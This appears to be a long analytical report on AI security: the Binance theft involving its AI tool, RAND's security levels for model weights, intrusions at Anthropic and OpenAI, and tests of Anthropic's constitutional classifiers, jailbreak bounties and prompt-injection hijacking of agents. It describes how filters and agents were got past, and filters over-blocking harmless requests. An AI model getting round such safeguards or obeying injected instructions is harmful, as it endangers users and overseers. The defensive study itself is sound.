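In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cyber expert says Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack. Another new element was the abuse of EIP-7702, a fairly recent feature, which probably did more than the AI tool to prolong the theft. Most of the other methods were older, since attackers have used sham interviews and tampered downloads for years. Markovic notes that TraderTraitor was also responsible for the $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

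The AI tool's role is also easy to overstate. In the timeline in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the hackers use the tool to get into two developers' systems, then attack the signing service nine days later with stolen credentials and a script. But the article opens by reporting that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. Binance's first statement did not mention an AI tool.

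Neither Muncaster nor Markovic explains how the hijacking worked, and the right defence depends on it. If the attackers planted instructions in something the tool read, this was goal hijack, and Binance should limit what the tool can do after reading untrusted text. If they used the tool through B's account, it was privilege abuse, and Binance should limit what the tool will do for someone in B's position. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits privilege abuse a little better, but the company would probably have done the same after a goal hijack.

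Tyler Reguly of Fortra, a security company, argues that employers should assume staff will attend interviews on company time and should control what a work laptop can download and run. Reguly concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work. Developers download and run unfamiliar code every day, so B's assignment would have looked routine.

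### Several checks that trusted the same computers

On paper, Binance had several layers of defence between a job applicant's laptop and the wallets. The AI tool presumably required a sign-in, deploying a container required a token, and the signing service kept the wallet keys away from engineers. Reuters reported that only a limited number of engineers had direct access to wallets.

The layers seem to have failed because each accepted requests that came from an engineer's computer with valid credentials, and the attackers controlled the computers. This would make the signing service a confused deputy. Restricting access to a few engineers did not help much either, because the June infection had shown the attackers whom to target.

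Binance needed a check that would still work when attackers controlled all three computers, which a stronger password or another token on the same laptops would not have provided. For example, the signing service could hold any unusually large transfer, and any new delegation, until someone outside the wallet team approves it on a separate device. An exchange cannot have people approve every withdrawal, but delegations from its own wallets should be rare enough for a person to examine each one.

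Unlike Binance's defences, Copilot's had no obvious weakness in common. Copilot lacked a control at the point where the model collected private data. Improving any one of the classifier, the link filter or the list of sites would still have made it more secure. At Binance, improving one credential check would have helped little as long as the attackers could act from the engineer's own computer.

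The alert on large transfers did not depend on the engineers' computers, and it worked. But the attackers moved the XRP out in four minutes, and a person can hardly read and understand an alert in that time. Only an automatic limit on signing could have reduced that part of the loss.

### Would a framework have exposed Binance's gap?

OWASP's list for agents was ten months old when the theft happened. A team that had worked through it would have had good reason to ask which computers the AI tool could affect, and on whose authority.

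The list would have helped less with the rest of the attack, because most of the steps would have been possible at a company with no AI. MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue covers attacks of that kind. Dividing the work between an AI team with one catalogue and a wallet team with another is risky. Each team could reasonably judge its own system safe, because the AI tool did not touch the wallets and the wallets accepted requests only from approved engineers. Tracing a path from an ordinary engineer's laptop through both systems reveals the danger.

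Nobody could fairly have expected Binance to foresee this malware or the invented company. Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters that it was "just getting barraged". If its defences had a 98% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 58 would succeed would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁸, or about 69%. A single success against an employee is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

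The same sum is a good reason to plan for a compromised laptop, and Binance could have seen that without hindsight because it had already dealt with one in June. It replaced the computer and reset the credentials, which was the standard response, and in a year with so many threats this one may not have stood out. But the reset only disabled the old credentials. By October, A's computer held a powerful deployment token, presumably a new one. If Binance had also classified the June infection under credential access, its staff would have had a reason to ask whether such a token should be on a laptop.

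## Guarding model weights: security levels matched to attackers

Nobody can freeze stolen model weights the way exchanges can sometimes freeze stolen cryptocurrency, as happened with almost half of Binance's losses. Whoever has the weights can copy them again and run the model without the company's filters against misuse.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND studied how attackers might steal a model's weights. It chose weights partly because they are easier to guard than most of an AI company's secrets. Few people need to read them directly, and a leading model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so an engineer can't memorise them as they could the model's design.

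### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and searched for evidence of real attacks. It identified 38 methods of attack, or vectors, in nine categories. It included a vector if somebody had used it successfully in the real world, and added a few that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge or that several experts said had happened in secret.

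| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Using a backdoor hidden in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
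| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from computer hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small malicious device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking in through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a company that fixes every software flaw can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

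### Five attackers and five levels

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gave each a matching security level. It defined the classes using rough upper limits on an attacker's people, time and money.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop it | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | No number set |
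| OC2, professional opportunist | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | No number set |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4, routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a leading state agency | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | 8 |

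RAND defines each security level by the attacker it is meant to stop. It lists sample controls for each level as a guide, not as a complete standard or a compliance scheme. A company could implement every control on the SL3 list and still not reach SL3, for instance if it overlooked a poorly protected copy of the weights.

To decide which security level a control belonged to, RAND asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 meant more than 80%. Controls against a vector generally start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. The scores are a rough summary of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they disagreed much more about state agencies than about ordinary criminals.

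RAND defines an independent layer as one that should stay secure even if every other layer has failed. By this strict test, Binance's sign-ins and tokens would probably have counted as a single layer, because they all relied on the engineers' computers being secure.

### How the controls on an insider grow

The attack vector RAND calls "bribes and cooperation" covers employees who knowingly help an attacker and those who think they are doing something harmless, such as trying out a new product for a fee. An attacker working for a foreign government can hide this and pose as whoever the employee is most likely to sympathise with.

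The experts gave this vector scores of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 for the five classes of attacker. Controls aimed at insiders therefore start at SL3. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

| Level | How a researcher reaches the weights | What stands in the way if an attacker has recruited that researcher |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Directly, if their group has access | A log of who opened the weights |
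| SL2 | Directly, but only on servers and with a hardware key | A log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Through a restricted interface; at most 20 people may make copies | Approval by several people, limits on output, and screening every six months |
| SL4 | Through special-purpose hardware attached to an isolated store | Output limits built into the hardware, a day's delay on changes to the interface code, and closer monitoring of staff |
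| SL5 | In person on an isolated network, or through a sealed device that cannot output the weights | A trusted colleague always present, and review by several people of anything that leaves the network |

At SL1 and SL2, the company mostly finds out afterwards who took the weights. From SL3, it tries to ensure that no single employee can take them. At SL5, it also provides physical protection for staff with sensitive access, because an attacker who can't bribe them may threaten them.

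Colleagues can also help spot insider threats. According to a US Defense Department study cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

### Two people, separate systems and sealed hardware

Two-person authorisation means that an employee cannot carry out a sensitive action until a second person approves it. A hardware key authenticates the employee making the request.

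The rule protects best when few people have access. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting any given employee, independently of the others. With 100 authorised employees, the chance of recruiting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the chance of recruiting at least two is about 26%. With 20 employees, the chances fall to about 18% and 1.7%. The rule can also fail if the second person approves a request without thinking, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did, or if an attacker has taken over that person's computer. RAND's one-day delay at SL4 addresses the second problem, since an attacker who has taken over two computers can't propose and approve a change to the interface code overnight.

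Separating storage from access lets researchers use the weights without being able to open the file. An interface might accept text and return only the model's answer. Its designers must consider what someone could do by repeating a permitted request. RAND gives the example of a function that reads out one weight at a time, which looks harmless but lets a patient user collect them all.

Hardware can protect the weights while the model is running. In confidential computing, the processor has a sealed area that creates its own encryption key and never releases it. Only approved code can run there, and that code decrypts the weights and outputs only the model's answer. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the method, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for full production use on AI chips, and existing versions did not withstand physical attacks. For SL5, RAND proposed tamper-proof devices that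 would hold the weights permanently, though it knew of no existing example.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Slowing down all outgoing data makes the size of the weights an advantage to the defender. One of RAND's suggestions for SL3 is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. A one-terabyte file would then take

10¹² bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

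At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any means, including on paper and discs. At that rate the file would take

1,000 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 20 months.

The SL5 limit is much looser because it does not rely on slowness alone. Several people must also review and approve everything that leaves.

A thief may not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well when each weight is shortened to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises designers to assume that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the file. Stealing a 100-gigabyte copy would take about 28 years at the SL3 rate and two months at the SL5 rate.

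Limits on individual users can also add up to a large total. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte file of weights, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. The attacker could remove 60% of the file in a year, far above the total of less than 1% that RAND suggests for the same environment. A company with a model of this size needs a limit on the total as well as on each account.

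Some of the experts thought these limits very useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Part of the difficulty is that a model's answers are also outgoing data. RAND's example for SL4 limits a protected site's total output per year to 5% of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. A single server writing 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, would send out about 126 gigabytes a year in ordinary answers.

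### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic adopted a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covers both misuse and theft. Against theft, the company added more than 100 controls, including these:

- **Two-party control.** An employee who needs access to the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request at that time, and the access expires automatically.
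- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and it can block unusual traffic.
- **Approved software only.** Company computers block programs that are not on an approved list.
- **Changes to code.** Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature.

For SL3, RAND suggests that 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is more, work on security. Anthropic was close to this, with about 5.2% of its employees working on security or related tasks.

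ASL-3 and SL3 share a number but differ in two ways that a count of controls would not show. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees who have no access to systems that process the weights. It left out employees who have such access or can request it, whereas RAND's SL3 should withstand even a senior researcher. Two-party control makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 will stop them. However, Anthropic's list of approved software resembles a control that RAND introduces only at SL4.

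Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and did not publish the rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. It was still removing exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and it promised further work on outgoing data and on threats from more sophisticated insiders.

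### SL5 in 2026

In 2024 RAND concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5. Much of the work since then has come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its co-lead wrote in *Security* that it aimed to make SL5 an option for American laboratories within three years (Thiergart, 2025). SL5 Task Force (2026) adds that a laboratory should be able to switch the protections on within six months of deciding to.

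The group's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is at version 0.1, released in March and updated in June. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that SAFE-AI also uses. Its 43 controls concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company must plan these years ahead. The target date is 2028 or 2029.

RAND has become more optimistic about securing data centres that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents an SL5 design for these facilities. It divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND believes that organisations can build such centres now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

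This does not contradict the target of 2028 or 2029. A centre that only runs models can have a few fixed tasks and a narrow interface. Researchers who train and modify models need far more freedom, and the weights need protection during that work too. RAND's claim is about what a builder could do, not evidence that an SL5 facility has withstood an attack.

### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems through software from other suppliers. The agents took less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on The Washington Post's reporting, adds that they reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal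 chats about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some customers' contact and account details. It said the intruders did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with Claude. They had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. The company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

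Cathedral sees this as a sign of a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the rules of the bug-bounty programme it was working under, and not fully disclosing what it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and judged that the researchers had found a major problem. He also said that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though this is hard for every company.

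The break-in at the personnel department did not lead to a theft of weights, which is what separate systems should achieve. But it is weak evidence of how strong the separation is. The published accounts do not show that Cathedral tried to get from the business systems to the weights, and researchers who limit what they touch don't test the separation as a thief who wants everything would. Also, the statement that the weights were safe comes from Anthropic.

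The business data, such as salary records and internal chats, could still help a later attacker decide which employee to bribe, much as details about Binance's wallet team helped the hackers choose their targets. At SL3, RAND would require any supplier whose software can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the company.

### A recorder behind a television

The other case concerns an alleged insider. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device to capture conversations about the company's technology.

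Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegations against an engineer, who is legally presumed innocent and whose defence has asked the public to withhold judgement. According to the allegations, staff found the recording device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. The engineer allegedly appeared on camera near the room several times, despite having no authority to enter it. On 5 October they allegedly went in and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag that also held the engineer's wallet and identity card.

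OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A microphone would be poorly suited to stealing a terabyte of weights, but it could capture ideas about how to train a better model, which are small enough to explain in a meeting. Two-party control and limits on outgoing data would not have stopped someone from recording that conversation. In a follow-up to its study of weights, RAND identified 44 ways to steal such insights and found the insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread among many people and places.

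If the allegations are true, an employee planted a device in a room they didn't have permission to use, and a search or a lucky discovery limited the damage. To counter this kind of threat, RAND introduces routine searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and bans phones and similar equipment near the network at SL4. The case can't show how often insiders try to steal secrets, because nobody knows how many devices go unnoticed. It also doesn't show whether an employee could have taken OpenAI's weights.

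### The cost to research

Stronger protection interferes with the work that makes models better and safer. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) give researchers full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules.

The one-gigabyte monthly quota shows how tight such limits can be. Suppose a researcher wants to export a model's internal state at one stage of its processing, and each token produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. The quota would run out after 50,000 tokens, less than half a novel. The researcher could analyse the data inside the protected system and take out only the results, but someone would have to build and maintain the tools for that.

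Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would reduce the disagreement, because more people could use the weights without being able to copy them. Anthropic says that its extra code reviews have not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. It gives no measurements, and isolated networks and compulsory delays would probably slow work much more than code review does.

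The SL5 Task Force's plan would let laboratories put off most of this cost until they choose to pay it. But a laboratory may decide too late, and new controls can't recover weights that somebody has already copied.

### Checking a laboratory's claim

An auditor can check whether a second person approves each request and whether the limit on outgoing data works. Checking that a company has reached a given security level is much harder, because each level is defined by the attacker it should stop. A company could hire ten experts with a budget of a million dollars to imitate OC3, and RAND recommends giving such testers employees' credentials so that they can also act as insiders. SL5 can't be tested this way, because no auditor can assemble a thousand people with a billion dollars and the powers of a state.

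The absence of known breaches is weak evidence that a company's weights are secure, since RAND warns that the most capable intruders often go undetected for years. At SL4, RAND also advises companies to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive, but outsiders would need those details to judge it. Anthropic has used outside auditors and holds several security certificates, but its ASL-3 report does not include how many simulated attacks succeeded. Anthropic also requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, so a full check would have to cover those partners too.

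Common standards would at least let auditors ask the same questions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the gaps in existing standards, using a threat model that included state attackers and sophisticated insiders. The agenda for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 overlay and on a RAND standard for SL3. NIST has also released a first draft of SP 800-239, its own analysis of AI data centres, as the law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). These efforts could lead to a useful test for SL3 fairly soon, because red teams can imitate the attacker. For SL5, outsiders would still have to rely heavily on the judgement of people who have secret knowledge of what states can do.

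## Anthropic's misuse filters: what stacking imperfect filters gains

A company can test its misuse filters by paying people to attack them and counting how often they succeed, whereas nobody can rehearse a billion-dollar theft of model weights. Anthropic has run such tests on several versions of its constitutional classifiers, models that screen requests to Claude and Claude's answers for dangerous content. The tests mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

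The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and retrain the filters.

The attacker here is the user, who has usually signed in with a valid account, so authentication does little to stop the attack.

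### The 2025 version: either filter can block

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the request and another on the answer. The second updates its score with every token Claude writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the filters. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it unusable as a product.

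Universal jailbreaks matter most because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, independently of the others, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even an imperfect filter can therefore greatly reduce the risk, whereas a single successful prompt injection may be enough to empty a mailbox. A universal jailbreak removes the filter's advantage because the same method works at every step.

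An improved version was practical to use. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The filters held for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak.

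In one apparent success against the prototype, the answer filter flagged the text correctly, but a programming error allowed up to 128 more tokens to reach the user. An error like that can defeat any number of good filters if they all rely on the same software to stop the answer.

### What the second filter added

Sharma and colleagues also measured each layer's contribution, using a sample of the prompts that participants had written.

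| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

The request filter stopped six out of seven attacks that got past the model's training, and the answer filter stopped three out of four of the rest. The answer filter may have done slightly worse because it was weaker, or because the attacks that reached it were ones that tend to fool both filters. Only a test of the answer filter on its own could distinguish between these explanations.

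The first row is low because many participants had changed the questions' meaning to get past the filters, so even an unprotected model often gave answers that didn't count. The table is therefore better evidence of how the layers compare than of how often a new attack would succeed.

### The 2026 version: a cheap check before a stronger one

Further testing showed that some attacks got past the 2025 design because each filter judged only one side of the conversation, and each side looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one classifier that reads the request and answer together. Testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

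A cascade reduces that computation by running a lightweight check first. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on similar filters for Google's models, cites a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer quickly rejected most candidates and left only the doubtful ones for analysis that needed more computation.

The final version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

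1. While Claude reads the request and writes its answer, a linear probe scores the exchange. The probe takes Claude's activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so one odd word does not set it off.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, Claude carries on. This happened with about 94.5% of traffic.
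4. If the average goes above the threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
5. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the total is too high, it blocks the answer.

The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because an alarm only triggers a second check. The probe also needs very little computation. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

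Training the probe was harder, because it has to score an answer before it is complete. Two answers can begin with the same harmless text even if only one becomes dangerous, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give that text a 50% score. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. The probe could then give the opening a low score and raise it later if the answer became dangerous.

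### One million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A check that uses little compute catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A stronger check also catches 90%, but wrongly flags only 1%. Assume the two checks' mistakes are independent within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones. These rates are hypothetical.

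| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 90 | 10 | 49,995 |
| Stronger check alone | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| Both must flag | 81 | 19 | about 500 |
| Either may flag | 99 | 1 | about 59,494 |

If both checks must flag a request, the service catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful ones and blocks 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% of the harmless ones. Compared with the stronger check alone, false alarms fall by 95%, but nearly twice as many harmful requests get through. If either check alone can block a request, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests get through, but the service refuses almost 60,000 harmless ones.

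The first rule also takes much less compute, because the stronger check runs only on the 50,085 requests that the weaker check flags. Under the second rule, it runs on the other 949,915.

The 2025 filters followed the "either" rule, while the 2026 cascade is closer to the "both" rule, although a very confident result from the probe can outweigh an uncertain one from the classifier. Putting a cheap check in front of a stronger one therefore saves money and reduces false alarms, but doesn't by itself stop more attacks. The two-step classifier in Claude Code's auto mode showed the same trade-off.

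Designers can recover some of the lost catches by making the first check more sensitive. If it caught 99% of harmful requests and flagged 10% of harmless ones, the pair would catch about 89 of the 100 harmful requests. The pair can't catch more than the 90 that the stronger check would catch alone. The change would also block about 1,000 harmless requests and give the stronger check twice as much to process.

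These results change if the two checks' errors are correlated. Under the "either" rule, more harm gets through if both checks miss the same requests, as in the earlier two-layer calculation. Under the "both" rule, checks that miss the same ten harmful requests catch 90 instead of 81. But if the weaker check also flags every harmless request that the stronger one wrongly flags, the service is back to 9,999 false alarms. Some overlap in false alarms is likely in practice, since a virologist's routine question could easily trigger both checks.

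Harmful requests are so rare that most blocks are mistakes even under the "both" rule. Of the 581 blocked requests, 81 (14%) are harmful. A company that closed accounts after a single block would mostly punish innocent users.

### Results for four versions

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and three newer designs, using eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as serious if one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

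| Version | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters, 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
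| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version of the filters adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

There is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break than the 2025 design, because the comparison rests on a single jailbreak. If the two were equally easy to break, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. Testers would still find one or none with probability e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7), or about 12%, by the Poisson formula for rare events. Anthropic also changed the questions, rewards and protected model between tests.

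The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original research to 0.05%, but the drop from the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073%, is only about a third. The final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its 0.05% figure comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything.

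The final version also provides some evidence for combining different kinds of control. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe and a language-model classifier agreed less closely than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while combining the two language-model classifiers helped only modestly. The probe uses Claude's internal activations and the classifier uses the text, which may explain why they make different mistakes.

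Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Lower accuracy gives some protection against an amateur who can't recognise a wrong answer, but the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers may find others that reduce it less.

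Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage version. But expert testers outside the programme found some for the version with two language models, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's results are therefore better evidence about people working mainly by hand than about the most capable attackers.

### Claude Fable 5: wider filters and more false alarms

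In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a filter flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. This happened in just under 5% of sessions at launch. The filters clearly intervened much more often than in the earlier test, where the figure was 0.05% of requests, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can include many requests and the new filters covered more subjects.

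Some false alarms came from plainly harmless questions. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist at Understanding AI set off a filter by asking "What is protein?" The filters also disrupted outside testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. If an attacker's request gets slightly past the filter, it will probably still fall within this margin, where answers do little harm.

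Despite the margin, there was a dispute over how serious one bypass was. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

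Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun work on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Ratings like these would improve on a simple count, which gives a minor bypass the same weight as a dangerous one.

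Anthropic retrained the biology filter in August, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology requests went to the less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. A better-trained filter can reduce false alarms without missing more harm, which changing a threshold cannot do. But Anthropic gives no miss rate for the old or new filter, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and how much from letting more of both through.

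Anthropic gives selected cybersecurity organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed. This spares legitimate experts many false alarms, but it makes authentication more important, because an attacker who takes over one of their accounts faces fewer filters.

### When the attacks are new

An older government test shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attacks. In January 2025, technical staff at what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how well an agent resisted hijacking through prompt injection. They ran an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks later used to test CaMeL.

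The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for the model being tested. They developed the attacks on one group of tasks and tested them on another, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for.

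Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would be almost certain. The agent must therefore have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others. The average also doesn't reflect how much the tasks differed in harm. One was to send an innocuous email, while another was to steal and delete files, then demand a ransom.

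The 81% figure is for a 2024 model and is no guide to current ones. Anthropic's more recent injection figures for Claude are far lower. But a defence that stops known attacks may still do much worse against attacks designed to defeat it.

Google took a similar approach with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which the attacks adapt to the defences, and it treats training the model and adding defences outside it as complementary.

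Later tests of misuse safeguards support this. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though protection had improved. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5.

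More than 1,000 hours of paid outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by its launch, but the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually. The company aims to make such jailbreaks difficult to develop, and to detect and stop them quickly through monitoring. It keeps customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose.

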